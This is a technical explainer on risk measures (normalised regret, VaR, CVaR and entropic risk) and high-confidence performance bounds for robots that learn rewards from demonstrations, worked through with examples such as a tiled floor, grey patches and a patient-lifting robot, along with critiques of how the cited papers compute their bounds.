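A score of 0 means the policy is optimal under that hypothesis, and a score of 1 means it is no better than random. Adding a constant to all the values or multiplying them all by 5 doesn't change the score. The three pairs of weights for the endless floor now give the same score. Trinh and colleagues tested limits from 0.1 to 0.5, reasoning that no reasonable user would accept more than half of a random policy's regret.

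The random policy is also a conventional choice of baseline, and it can decide between A and B even though nobody would ever run it. Suppose that moving at random is worth 4 if the owner wants speed and −1 if the owner wants thoroughness. B's regret of 2 under speed is a third of the possible 6, and A's regret of 1 under thoroughness is half of the possible 2, so B has the better worst case. If moving at random is worth 6 and −4 instead, B's regret is half of the possible 4 and A's is a fifth of the possible 5, so A has the better worst case.

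Normalising also hides how much is at stake under each hypothesis. If a hypothesis makes all policies nearly equal in value, the denominator is tiny, and a trivial loss can count as much as a disaster under another hypothesis. This may be appropriate when the reward scales are arbitrary, but it is a poor choice if the engineer knows that one hypothesis involves broken crockery and another involves injured people.

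Trinh and colleagues leave out the division when the robot chooses where to ask for its next demonstration, reasoning that the robot only has to compare states. But the denominator differs between hypotheses, so leaving it out gives more influence to hypotheses with large rewards and can change which state ranks highest.

They also propose a measure for robots that already have a working policy, namely the percentage improvement over that baseline:

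**improvement = (V_policy − V_baseline) ÷ V_baseline**

Dividing the improvement by the baseline's value cancels the scale but makes the result depend on the zero point again. A policy worth 10 improves on a baseline worth 8 by 25%. If we subtract 20 from both, the same formula gives 2 ÷ −12, or −17%, so the better policy looks worse than the baseline. The measure makes sense only if the baseline's value is positive and zero has a real meaning.

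### The demonstrator as the comparison

The optimal policy is a demanding comparison, and finding it means solving a planning problem for every sampled hypothesis. A cheaper comparison is the demonstrator, whose feature counts the engineer can estimate once from the recorded runs. Brown and colleagues use the policy's value minus the demonstrator's. They call this baseline regret, although a positive number means that the policy does better. With linear rewards it is

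**margin over the demonstrator = w · (μ_policy − μ_demonstrator)**

Javed and colleagues point out that the subtraction cancels any feature that the policy and the demonstrator encounter equally often, so uncertainty about that feature's weight no longer affects the risk. Risk comes only from doing something the demonstrator didn't do or leaving out something the demonstrator did.

The tiled floor shows the effect. The shortcut crosses two white tiles and one red, and the detour crosses seven white. Suppose the demonstrator also crossed seven white tiles on another part of the floor. In one hypothesis, the penalty is 1 for a white tile and 11 for a red one. In the other, the penalties are 5 for white and 7 for red. The penalties sum to 12 in both cases, so the two hypotheses are on the same L1 scale.

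| Quantity | Shortcut: only red is bad, both are bad | Detour: only red is bad, both are bad | Better worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −13, −17 | −7, −35 | Shortcut |
| Regret to the optimum | 6, 0 | 0, 18 | Shortcut |
| Margin over the demonstrator | −6, +18 | 0, 0 | Detour |

The detour is safest by the last measure because it repeats the demonstrator's path exactly. It may still earn a very low reward, but the demonstrator would have earned the same. This is why Brown and colleagues' two versions took different routes on their floor.

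Javed and colleagues note that a robot that maximises this margin can gain by seeking out or avoiding a feature more than the demonstrator did, if the posterior gives high confidence that the feature is good or bad. It copies the demonstrator only where the weights are uncertain. This works well if the demonstrator was competent, but a policy that exactly matches a poor performance still gets a reassuring score of 0.

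Brown and Niekum prefer regret relative to the optimum partly for this reason. Regret doesn't depend on which states the demonstrator happened to visit, so it works with noisy or partial demonstrations. It also covers every state the robot might start from, including those without a demonstration. Plain value is a sound choice only if the hypotheses share a meaningful zero, for instance if each assigns 0 to leaving the robot switched off.

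### Value-at-risk and the average beyond it

Below, X is the quantity the engineer has chosen, with higher values better (for regret, X is negative regret). X takes one value for each reward hypothesis, with that hypothesis's probability.

An example from Javed and colleagues has few enough hypotheses to work through by hand. They simulated a small robot travelling to a goal with grey patches in its way, which they compare to grass that is probably easy to cross but may hide mud or holes. The robot starts with these probabilities for b, the payoff for entering a patch:

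| Payoff b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The printed reward formula subtracts b, which would make −500 a large gain. But the paper describes the patches as favourable on average with some chance of being highly unfavourable. That fits only if b is added, so this report adds it. The average payoff is then 5, and a robot that maximises average reward drives straight through them.

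Value-at-risk at confidence level α is the highest number that X reaches or exceeds with a probability of at least α:

**VaR = the largest x for which P(X ≥ x) ≥ α**

The payoff is −40 or better with probability 0.95, so VaR is −40 at α = 0.95. It is 0 or better with probability 0.9, so VaR is 0 at α = 0.9. CVaR is the average payoff over the worst 1 − α of the probability. At α = 0.95, the worst 5% is the −500 case, so CVaR is −500. At α = 0.9, the worst 10% is half −500 and half −40, so CVaR is −270.

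| α | Share in the tail | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 0 | −135 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0 | −270 |
| 0.95 | 5% | −40 | −500 |
| 0.96 | 4% | −500 | −500 |

VaR doesn't measure how bad payoffs get beyond the edge of the tail. If the worst payoff were −5 million instead of −500, VaR at α = 0.95 would still be −40. VaR can also jump when α changes slightly. It falls from −40 at α = 0.95 to −500 at α = 0.96, the level Javed and colleagues used in this experiment. CVaR changes gradually with α and is never higher than VaR.

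Textbooks often define CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below VaR, which is correct for smooth distributions but fails here. At α = 0.95, the outcomes at or below −40 have a total probability of 10% and average −270, but the correct CVaR is −500. At α = 0.9, the textbook definition gives −90 instead of −270. Both errors make the policy look safer than it is. A posterior made of samples always puts positive probability on individual outcomes, so programs need a definition that can count only part of an outcome's probability.

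CVaR is also called average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk, expected shortfall and superquantile (Royset, 2022, *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*).

### A formula that locates the tail by itself

The standard definition for computation comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, who were looking for a practical way to reduce the risk of large losses on investment portfolios. For a quantity where higher is better, the formula is

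**CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − E[(σ − X)₊] ÷ (1 − α) ]**

Here σ is a trial threshold, (σ − X)₊ is the shortfall below it (σ − X if X is below σ, and 0 otherwise), and E is the average over all hypotheses.

The expression inside the brackets follows from the simple definition in three steps, if we assume for the moment that X has a smooth distribution and that σ is the VaR:

1. CVaR is the average of X within the tail, E[X | X ≤ σ].
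2. Since X = σ − (σ − X), this equals σ minus the average shortfall within the tail.
3. The shortfall is 0 outside the tail, and the tail has probability 1 − α. The average shortfall within the tail is therefore the overall average shortfall divided by 1 − α.

We don't need to know VaR in advance, because maximizing over σ finds it. Raising σ slightly raises the first term and the shortfall of every hypothesis already below σ by the same amount. The bracketed expression therefore changes at a rate of 1 − P(X < σ) ÷ (1 − α). It rises while less than 1 − α of the probability lies below σ and falls once more than that does, so it peaks at VaR, where the tail begins.

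For the grey patches at α = 0.9, the trial thresholds give these results:

| Threshold σ | Average shortfall | σ − shortfall ÷ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −500 | 0 | −500 |
| −40 | 23 | −270 |
| 0 | 27 | −270 |
| 40 | 39 | −350 |
| 50 | 45 | −400 |

The maximum is −270, as before, and this calculation needs no rule for splitting the probability of a single payoff. The bracketed expression reaches that maximum at every threshold from −40 to 0. When thresholds tie like this, VaR is the largest of them, which is 0 here. The expression is linear between neighbouring payoffs, so a program only has to try the payoffs that occur in the sample.

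Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) assumed a distribution without jumps in their proof and left the general case for a later paper. Föllmer and Weber's *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (2015) gives the general formula. In practice, the formula is useful mainly because it lets a computer search for the best threshold and policy in a single optimisation, which step four relies on.

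### Coherence, or whether hedging looks like a good idea

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have. For a score where higher is better, they are:

- **Monotonicity:** if one policy does at least as well as another under every hypothesis, its score is at least as high.
- **Translation:** adding a sure amount to every outcome raises the score by that amount.
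- **Homogeneity:** doubling every outcome doubles the score.
- **Superadditivity:** the score for two things taken together is at least the sum of their separate scores.

CVaR has all four properties, and VaR lacks superadditivity. Föllmer and Weber prove this with two unlikely losses. Each is just rare enough to leave VaR unaffected, but the chance that at least one occurs is high enough to change it. In the equivalent example for a robot, crossing the lawn is worth −100 under hypotheses with a total probability of 4%, crossing the gravel is worth −100 under a different 4%, and both routes are otherwise worth 0. A third policy makes half its trips by each route, so it is worth −50 under hypotheses with a total probability of 8%.

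| Policy | Average | VaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | −4 | 0 | −80 |
| Gravel | −4 | 0 | −80 |
| Half the trips each way | −4 | −50 | −50 |

Under VaR, each single route counts as perfectly safe and the hedge is penalised. The hedge scores better under CVaR because hedging halves the damage in any one case.

The same numbers apply to a robot that makes only one trip and tosses a coin to choose the route, but here the coin provides no real hedge. The probability of a disaster is 4% with or without the coin, and CVaR improves only because policy value averages over the coin's two outcomes. An optimiser can therefore improve CVaR just by adding randomness.

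Föllmer and Weber find homogeneity questionable in finance because it implies that an acceptable investment stays acceptable at any size. Homogeneity is convenient for reward posteriors because multiplying the rewards under all hypotheses by the same factor can't change which policy has the best CVaR. The engineer therefore only has to consider the relative scale of rewards across hypotheses.

VaR has the advantage of being statistically robust. Small changes in the distribution, including changes to a few extreme values, usually move a quantile very little. Föllmer and Weber note that CVaR lacks this robustness by design, because it is supposed to respond to the tail. An estimate of CVaR therefore depends on how well the sampler explored the least favourable rewards, where it has the fewest samples. Brown and Niekum chose VaR for their bounds because it is widely known and easy to compute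 from samples, and they add that CVaR or another measure could replace it. VaR is much harder to optimise, for computational reasons covered in step four.

### CVaR as distrust of the posterior

CVaR has a second definition that doesn't mention a tail. Let an adversary change the probabilities of the hypotheses in order to make the policy's average value as low as possible. The new probabilities must sum to 1, and none may exceed 1/(1 − α) times the original. The lowest average the adversary can reach is the CVaR:

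**CVaR = min over q of Σ qᵢxᵢ, where 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ ÷ (1 − α) and Σ qᵢ = 1**

Here pᵢ is the posterior probability of hypothesis i, xᵢ is the policy's score under it, and qᵢ is the adversary's new probability. Föllmer and Weber give this as the dual representation of CVaR.

For the grey patches at α = 0.9, the cap is ten times the original probability. The adversary raises the probability of −500 from 0.05 to 0.5 and puts the remaining 0.5 on −40, so the average payoff is −270. At α = 0.95, the cap is twenty times the original probability, so the adversary can put all the probability on −500.

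This explains the shortcut's scores on the tiled floor, where the ordinary average was −4 − 48p and the average over the worst 5% was −4 − 960p, with p being the small probability that a red tile carries a penalty of 50. The adversary multiplies p by 20, so the robot switches to the detour at a twentieth of the probability at which it would switch under the ordinary average.

Royset describes this as allowing for an imperfect model of the uncertainty. That is valuable for reward posteriors because their tails depend heavily on the prior. If a better prior would have led to a posterior in which no hypothesis has more than twenty times its present probability, the policy's average value under that posterior is at least its present CVaR at α = 0.95.

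Multiplying a reward function's probability by twenty has no effect if that probability is zero, so the protection fails if the prior ruled out the true reward or the sampler never reached it.

Removing the cap gives the worst case, which is the lowest score under any hypothesis with a probability above zero. Anderson, Xu and Zhang (2014) analyse how CVaR approaches the worst case as α approaches 1. For the grey patches, CVaR equals the worst case by α = 0.95, because the worst hypothesis has a probability of 5%.

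The lowest value in a set of posterior samples is awkward to report because it depends on how many samples were drawn. If the policy's values are normally distributed, the lowest of 100 independent samples lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of 10,000 lies about 3.9 below. Estimates of VaR and CVaR at a fixed α instead converge as samples accumulate.

### Entropic risk

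The entropic risk measure replaces the sharp edge of the tail with weights that grow smoothly as outcomes get worse:

**entropic score = −(1/θ) × log E[exp(−θX)]**

The parameter θ sets how sensitive the score is to risk. The score approaches the average as θ approaches 0, and the worst case as θ grows without limit. For the grey patches, the score is about −3 when θ = 0.001, −210 when θ = 0.01 and −470 when θ = 0.1.

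This measure also has an adversary who changes the probabilities, but with no cap on the changes. Instead, the adversary faces a penalty for moving away from the posterior, equal to the relative entropy (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) divided by θ. A larger θ means a smaller penalty for the same change.

The entropic measure lacks homogeneity, so the meaning of θ depends on the units of reward. If all the payoffs for the grey patches were ten times as large, the score at θ = 0.001 would fall from −3 to about −2,100, rather than to −30. An α of 0.95 refers to the worst 5% in any task, but a value of θ doesn't carry over between tasks in this way. Javed and colleagues set θ to 0.001 for balancing a pole on a cart and to 1 for a trash-collecting robot.

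They tried the entropic measure because CVaR has kinks where a hypothesis enters or leaves the tail, and they suspected that these kinks made training unstable when the robot optimized only for the tail. The entropic measure is smooth everywhere, but the results were similar. The main difference was in the task with the grey patches. When the robot gave little or no weight to the average, it cut through the edge of a patch under the entropic measure but stayed out of the patches entirely under CVaR.

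### When the values follow a bell curve

If the weights have a joint normal distribution, the value of any policy is normal too, because it is a weighted sum of them. Rockafellar and Uryasev give closed formulas for this case. With mean m and standard deviation s, they amount to

**VaR = m − z·s and CVaR = m − [φ(z) ÷ (1 − α)]·s**

where z is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability α, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve there. The entropic score also has a simple form, m − θs²/2.

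| α | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | m − 1.282 s | m − 1.755 s |
| 0.95 | m − 1.645 s | m − 2.063 s |
| 0.99 | m − 2.326 s | m − 2.665 s |

The choice between VaR and CVaR hardly matters here. CVaR at α = 0.95 nearly equals VaR at α = 0.98, and if two policies have equal means, the one with the smaller standard deviation scores better on every measure in this section except the average. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove a version of this for portfolios, showing that minimising VaR, CVaR or variance gives the same portfolio when returns are normal and the constraint on average return is binding.

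The measures disagree when the distribution is lopsided, and formulas that assume a normal distribution then give the wrong values. The payoff for the grey patches has a standard deviation of about 118. For α = 0.95, the formulas give a VaR of −190 and a CVaR of −239, but the true values are −40 and −500. Summarising this posterior by its mean and standard deviation would therefore understate the average tail loss by about half.

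### Converting between papers

Works on this subject use the same letters for different things, and some measure losses while others measure gains. For a loss Z, higher values are worse, so the tail is at the upper end. VaR is then the smallest number that Z stays at or below with probability at least α, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula becomes the minimum over σ of σ + E[(Z − σ)₊] ÷ (1 − α).

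| Work | How it writes α = 0.95 | What it measures | Symbols and terms to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Niekum | α = 0.95 | Regret to the optimum; higher is worse | c is the demonstrator's reliability, β here |
| Trinh and colleagues | α = 0.95 | Normalised regret; higher is worse | For improvement over a baseline, they take the 1 − α quantile |
| Brown and colleagues | α = 0.95 | Value or margin over the demonstrator; higher is better | "Baseline regret" is positive when the policy beats the demonstrator |
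| Javed and colleagues | α = 0.95 | Value or margin over the demonstrator; higher is better | In the appendix on entropic risk, α is θ here |
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | β = 0.95 | Financial loss; higher is worse | α is the threshold, σ here |
| Föllmer and Weber | λ = 0.05 | Capital needed to cover a position; higher is worse | Their VaR and CVaR are the negatives of those here, and γ is θ here |

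## Step three: bounding the performance of a given policy

The hospital's question about its patient-lifting robot is an example of what Brown and Niekum call high-confidence policy evaluation, which means bounding the regret of a given policy when the true reward is unknown. The engineer knows how actions change the state and has some demonstrations, but has no reward function and no record of rewards received. In slides for a 2018 talk, Brown and Niekum give the intended output as "I'm 95% confident my performance is ε-close to optimal."

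In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer can estimate a new policy's value from logged rewards, but here the log contains only states and actions. The policy is usually the optimal one for the most probable reward, but it can come from any source, including hand-tuning or training for another task.

### Bounds from feature counts alone

An engineer can get a bound without a posterior. With a linear reward, a policy falls short of the demonstrator by w · (μ_demo − μ_policy). If the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, the worst case puts all the weight on the feature where the two counts differ most:

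**worst-case bound = largest gap between μ_demo and μ_policy in any one feature**

If the demonstrator is optimal, this is also a bound on regret to the optimum.

On the tiled floor, suppose the demonstrator takes the detour over seven white tiles and the robot takes the shortcut over two white tiles and one red. The counts differ by 5 for white and 1 for red, so the bound is 5. The regret would reach 5 if the owner wanted the robot to cross as many white tiles as possible, but someone with that preference would never have headed for the exit. If both colours carry penalties, the shortcut's regret compared with the detour is at most 1.

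The demonstrator's true feature counts are also unknown, and a handful of demonstrations gives only a rough estimate. Older bounds allow for this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its true mean. Brown and Niekum rearranged a 2008 theorem by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire to get a bound for m demonstrations and k features:

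**bound = 3 ÷ (1 − γ) × √[(2 ÷ m) × ln(2k ÷ δ)]**

Here γ is the discount factor and δ is the chance that unrepresentative demonstrations make the bound false. Halving the bound takes four times as many demonstrations. The formula applies only to policies from certain algorithms that match feature counts, and it ignores which actions the demonstrator passed over.

### Sorting the sampled losses

Brown and Niekum's own method uses the posterior:

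1. Draw N reward hypotheses from the posterior.
2. Under each one, compute the policy's regret to the optimum.
3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Find the α quantile. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, this is the 950th loss.
5. Move a few places further up the list to allow for the limited number of samples, and report the loss found there.

Computing regret requires the value of the optimal policy under every hypothesis. The sampler has usually computed these values already, because the softmax likelihood depends on the optimal Q-values.

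The adjustment in the last step follows from a counting argument. Let B be the number of sampled losses that lie below the posterior's true VaR. If the samples are independent and the losses have a smooth distribution, each one lies below VaR with probability α, so B has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The kth smallest loss is at or above VaR exactly when no more than k − 1 losses lie below it:

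**P(kth smallest loss ≥ VaR) = P(B ≤ k − 1)**

The engineer picks the smallest k that makes this probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of a sampling error. For N = 1,000 and α = 0.95, B has a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or 6.9. With δ = 0.05, the normal approximation gives a limit of 950 + 1.645 × 6.9 = 961.3. Because B is a whole number, the usual correction requires k − 1 + ½ to be at least this limit. So k must be at least 961.8, and the engineer uses the 962nd loss.

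| Reported loss (out of 1,000) | Chance that it is at or above the true VaR |
|---|---|
| 950th | 46% |
| 961st | 94.0% |
| 962nd | 95.6% |

The formula that Brown and Niekum print gives 961. Their derivation allows k losses below VaR instead of k − 1, so they subtract the final ½ where they should add it. Trinh and colleagues state the condition correctly, with k − 1, but then use the binomial's 95% point as the index without adding the 1 back. Real Statistics' *Non-parametric Tolerance Interval* adds the 1 in its rule for the same problem. The off-by-one error reduces the sampling confidence from the stated 95% to 94%, which is unlikely to have changed any published result. Software can compute the binomial probabilities exactly, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

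The technique is much older than its use on rewards. The National Academies' *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) describes the same sorting and counting, and *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) uses the binomial distribution to find the error in a simulated quantile. The technique works for any distribution of losses, including one with jumps, as *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) explains. Regret often has a jump at zero, because a policy can be exactly optimal under many hypotheses.

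Independence is harder to get, because neighbouring entries in a Markov chain resemble each other. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, dropped the first 100 and kept every twentieth, which left 495 entries. If 1,000 entries carry only as much information as 250 independent ones, the engineer should report roughly the 976th loss instead of the 962nd. Adjustments like this don't help if the chain never reached an important region of reward space.

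A similar bound on CVaR also requires a known limit on how large a loss can be. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) points out that this is true of any finite-sample upper bound on CVaR or on an average. Without a limit, a loss too rare to appear in the sample could be large enough to change the answer. Regret, the loss here, can't exceed 10 when the features are between 0 and 1, the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

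### One matrix product

Bayesian REX bounds the policy's value instead of its regret, so step 2 no longer requires planning. Brown and colleagues estimate the policy's feature counts Φ once and stack the N sampled weight vectors into a matrix W, with one row per hypothesis. The product WΦ lists the policy's value under each hypothesis, and they use the 5th percentile of these values as a lower bound.

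Evaluating a policy exactly on a grid of 81 tiles takes on the order of 81³, or about 530,000, operations. Repeating this for 10,000 hypotheses would take 5.3 billion. With eight features, the policy can instead be evaluated once, and the matrix product that gives its value under all 10,000 hypotheses adds only 80,000 operations.

Brown and colleagues use the plain quantile as their bound, without moving it outward, and they used these bounds to rank Atari policies by risk. If the 9,750 samples they kept for Atari were independent, the adjustment would replace the 488th-lowest value (the 5% point) with about the 452nd-lowest (the 4.6% point).

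The Bayesian REX paper uses different notation from Brown and Niekum's. It uses δ for the size of the tail, which is 1 − α here, and has no symbol for the sampling error.

### What the percentages refer to

Someone who reads "95% confidence" beside a bound could understand any of these claims:

- Given the demonstrations and the model, the probability that the policy's true regret is at or below the posterior's VaR is at least α.
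- If the engineer repeated the sampling many times, the reported loss would be at or above that VaR in at least 1 − δ of the runs.
- Across many real tasks, the reported bound is true in a certain share of cases, called its coverage.

The confidence level 1 − δ accounts only for sampling error. A longer run makes the reported loss a better estimate of the posterior's VaR, but it can't correct a posterior that is wrong about the human.

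If the true reward is like one more independent draw from the posterior, its loss is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,001 gaps before, between and after the 1,000 sampled losses. It is therefore at or below the 962nd with a probability of 962/1,001, or 96.1%. Multiplying the two percentages, to get 0.95 × 0.95 or about 90%, would understate this probability. The loss is at or below the 950th with a probability of 94.9%, so the plain quantile is nearly right on average, even though it falls below VaR in more than half of runs. The adjustment to the 962nd loss protects against an unlucky run.

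A bound's posterior probability guarantees its coverage in real tasks only under strong conditions. The human's reward must be drawn from the prior, and the human must choose actions as the likelihood assumes, with the right β. Across tasks generated this way, a bound with posterior probability α holds in at least a fraction α of cases. The guarantee does not apply to any particular reward function, or to a population of users whose rewards are distributed differently from the prior.

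In the tiled-floor example, suppose the posterior after the demonstrations gives a 2% probability that the penalty for red is 50 and a 98% probability that it is 2, and the robot takes the shortcut. Its regret compared with the detour is 0 if the penalty is mild and 45 if it is severe. At α = 0.95, the bound is 0. If 100 owners give the same demonstrations and 98 of them dislike red only mildly, the bound holds for those 98 but is too low by 45 for the other two, however many samples the engineer draws. If a company sells mainly to people who strongly dislike red tiles, the bound would fail for most of its customers.

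Brown and colleagues require the policy's value under the demonstrator's true reward to be at or above the bound with the stated probability. A posterior quantile meets this requirement only if that probability is calculated under the posterior.

A guarantee that holds for every candidate reward requires a different approach. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves one for a learner that answers a series of questions and sees a demonstrated answer after each. The demonstrations need not be optimal, and the learner never observes its reward. Over T rounds, its total regret grows at most in proportion to √(T × log |R|), where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, so squaring the number of candidates raises the bound by only 41%. The guarantee doesn't depend on a prior, but the true reward must be among the candidates. It also bounds total regret over many rounds,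 so the hospital can't use it to decide whether a particular policy is ready.

### Tests on grids and in traffic

Brown and Niekum tested their bound on 200 random grids of 81 tiles with eight kinds of terrain. A move went in the chosen direction 70% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. For each grid they drew a random weight vector as the true reward, generated optimal demonstrations of 100 steps each, and set β to 100 to match a near-perfect demonstrator.

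One comparison used policies from Abbeel and Ng's Projection algorithm, which tries to match the demonstrator's feature counts. The error below is the bound minus the true regret, averaged over the grids. All the bounds use 95% confidence, which for the first two is the sampling confidence.

| Bound | Error, 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of bounds that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
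| VaR at α = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| VaR at α = 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Hoeffding-style (Syed and Schapire) | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 1.0 |

Brown and Niekum calculate that the Hoeffding-style bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. Regret in this task can't exceed 10, so bounds of 142.59 and 47.53 are useless. The formula in the paper's appendix instead gives a bound of about 102 for one demonstration at the stated settings, and about 11,800 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The comparison has the same result with either set of numbers.

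The worst-case bound from feature counts is a more serious alternative to the VaR bounds. It was always true when the robot followed the optimal policy for the most probable reward, but it was much looser. Brown and Niekum also tested optimal policies after changing the action on up to 64 of the 81 tiles to a wrong one. After one demonstration, accuracy fell for every bound except VaR at α = 0.99. After nine demonstrations, the bounds were true more than 95% of the time, even for the policies with the most wrong actions.

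These tests meet the conditions for coverage almost exactly, because the true weights came from the same uniform distribution that served as the prior and the demonstrators were as reliable as the model assumed. An accuracy of 0.98 for a bound at α = 0.95 shows that the sampler and the sorting work, and that the method is slightly conservative when its assumptions hold. It is weak evidence about human demonstrators. In the same paper, setting β too high for demonstrators who sometimes acted at random often made the bounds too low.

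The driving test had no true reward function. A car on a three-lane highway moved faster than the traffic and could leave the road on either side. Brown and Niekum generated one 100-step demonstration that avoided collisions and changed lanes at random, then bounded the regret of three policies. "Right-safe" avoids other cars but prefers the right lane, "on-road" ignores other cars, and "nasty" tries to hit them.

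| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound from feature counts | VaR bound at α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-safe | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| On-road | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Nasty | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

Feature counts make right-safe, the safest policy, look the worst. The demonstrator used all the lanes and right-safe mostly uses one, so their lane counts differ greatly, while collisions have little effect on the counts because they take up few time steps even for a bad driver. The posterior also accounts for what the demonstrator did when another car was ahead, which makes reward hypotheses that depend only on lanes improbable. The VaR bounds rank the policies correctly, but the gap between right-safe and on-road is small. The figures are averages over 20 runs, so single runs may have ranked these two in the opposite order.

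### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

A robot can keep asking for demonstrations until the bound is low enough. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) computes a separate VaR of regret for each starting state. The robot asks what to do in the state with the highest VaR, updates the posterior, and stops when the highest VaR falls below a limit ε. On grids with 48 features, this reduced the loss faster than asking in random states or in states where the demonstrator's action was hardest to predict.

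The state with the highest VaR is not always the best one to ask about. In an example from *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robot makes a choice worth +2 or −2 and then another worth +10 or −10, without knowing which option is better in either case. Regret from the first state includes the mistake the robot may make in the second. With a discount factor above 0.8, the first state has the higher VaR, so the robot asks about the choice with the smaller stakes.

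Trinh and colleagues turned the bound into a general test of whether a robot has seen enough, which they call demonstration sufficiency. After each demonstration, the robot samples the posterior again, finds the optimal policy for the most probable reward, and computes a VaR bound on that policy's normalised regret. It stops when

**VaR of normalised regret ≤ ε**

With ε = 0.3 and α = 0.95, the robot stops when it is 95% sure that it loses at most 30% of what a random policy would lose.

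They compared this rule with two borrowed from supervised learning. One has the robot stop when its policy has stayed the same for p demonstrations in a row. The other has it set aside every ith demonstration and stop when its policy agrees with all the ones set aside. They ran the tests on a grid, a driving task, a simulated lunar lander and Lavaworld, in which a robot arm moves smoothly to a goal while avoiding lava.

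The F1 score, TP ÷ (TP + ½(FP + FN)), measured accuracy. In a true positive (TP), the robot stops with its true regret within the limit. In a false positive (FP), it stops too early, and in a false negative (FN), it keeps asking when its policy is already good enough. A perfect score is 1. F1 weights both errors equally, although stopping too early is the dangerous one.

In the grid and driving tasks, the regret rule scored near 1.00 at every limit from 0.1 to 0.5 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out set. Across all tasks, its F1 scores were significantly higher than those of the unchanged-policy rule, but not significantly higher than those of the held-out set. The unchanged-policy rule needed fewer demonstrations in the grid and driving tasks, with a median difference of 12%. But it often stopped too early, since a policy can stay the same because the last few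 demonstrations all showed the same thing.

Letting the robot choose where to ask saved another 13%. A version that stops when the robot is confident of beating an existing policy by 20%, 40% or 60% had F1 scores between 0.95 and 1.00.

Trinh and colleagues also calculated how many demonstrations the Hoeffding-style bounds would need. Abbeel and Ng's bound requires 1.6 million for a limit of 0.1 and 65,000 for a limit of 0.5. These numbers match the formula for raw regret, with four features and a discount factor of 0.95, so they don't seem to account for the normalisation. Accounting for it would change the numbers, but probably not enough to make the older bounds practical.

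Eleven people then taught the robot through a web page, without knowing which stopping rule was in use. In the grid task they mostly worked from a reward function they were given, and in the driving task they wrote their own. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot's policy matched their intentions.

| | Regret bound (ε = 0.3) | Unchanged policy (p = 3) | Held-out set (i = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
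| Grid: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. The robot also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in the simulations, which Trinh and colleagues attribute to people choosing informative examples. Of the actions people demonstrated, 14% were suboptimal in the grid and 8% in driving. The results cover effort and satisfaction, but not how often a robot that stopped actually had a regret below 0.3.

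If the prior and likelihood are correct, checking the bound after every demonstration and stopping at the first success does not invalidate the posterior, because the probability of each hypothesis depends on the evidence and not on the reason for stopping. However, each check is another chance for sampling error to make the bound too low. If the model is wrong, this rule will also tend to stop when the posterior is too optimistic.

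### Probably approximately correct policies

The stopping rule doesn't show how many demonstrations the robot will need, or that it will ever stop. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses this with a criterion from learning theory. A policy is probably approximately correct (PAC) if

**P(regret ≤ ε | demonstrations) ≥ α**

The paper writes α as 1 − δ. For a given policy, the criterion is equivalent to requiring the VaR of regret to be at most ε, so it differs from Trinh and colleagues' rule mainly in using raw regret.

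The paper's method, PAC-EIG, requests the demonstration expected to provide the most information about the robot's mistakes. It compares the robot's action in each state with every alternative and classifies the result as no loss, a loss below (1 − γ)ε, or a larger loss. It calculates these losses by assuming that the robot acts optimally afterward.

The argument that this eventually succeeds runs as follows:

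1. If no policy meets the criterion, some state has a probability of at least (1 − α) divided by the number of states that the robot's action there loses (1 − γ)ε or more.
2. The robot always picks the action most likely to be optimal, so there is also a reasonable chance that its action in that state is right. A softmax demonstrator would behave differently in the two cases, so watching one there provides at least a fixed minimum of information.
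3. The robot's initial uncertainty about the three classes is finite. Dividing it by the minimum gain per query gives a limit on the expected number of queries.

Earlier theory of this kind assumed a perfect demonstrator, and the paper presents this as the first such guarantee for active learning from imperfect ones. With S states and A actions, the limit is

**4 × ln 3 × A³ × (A − 1)⁴ × S² ÷ [(1 − α) × (1 − e^(−β(1 − γ)ε))²]**

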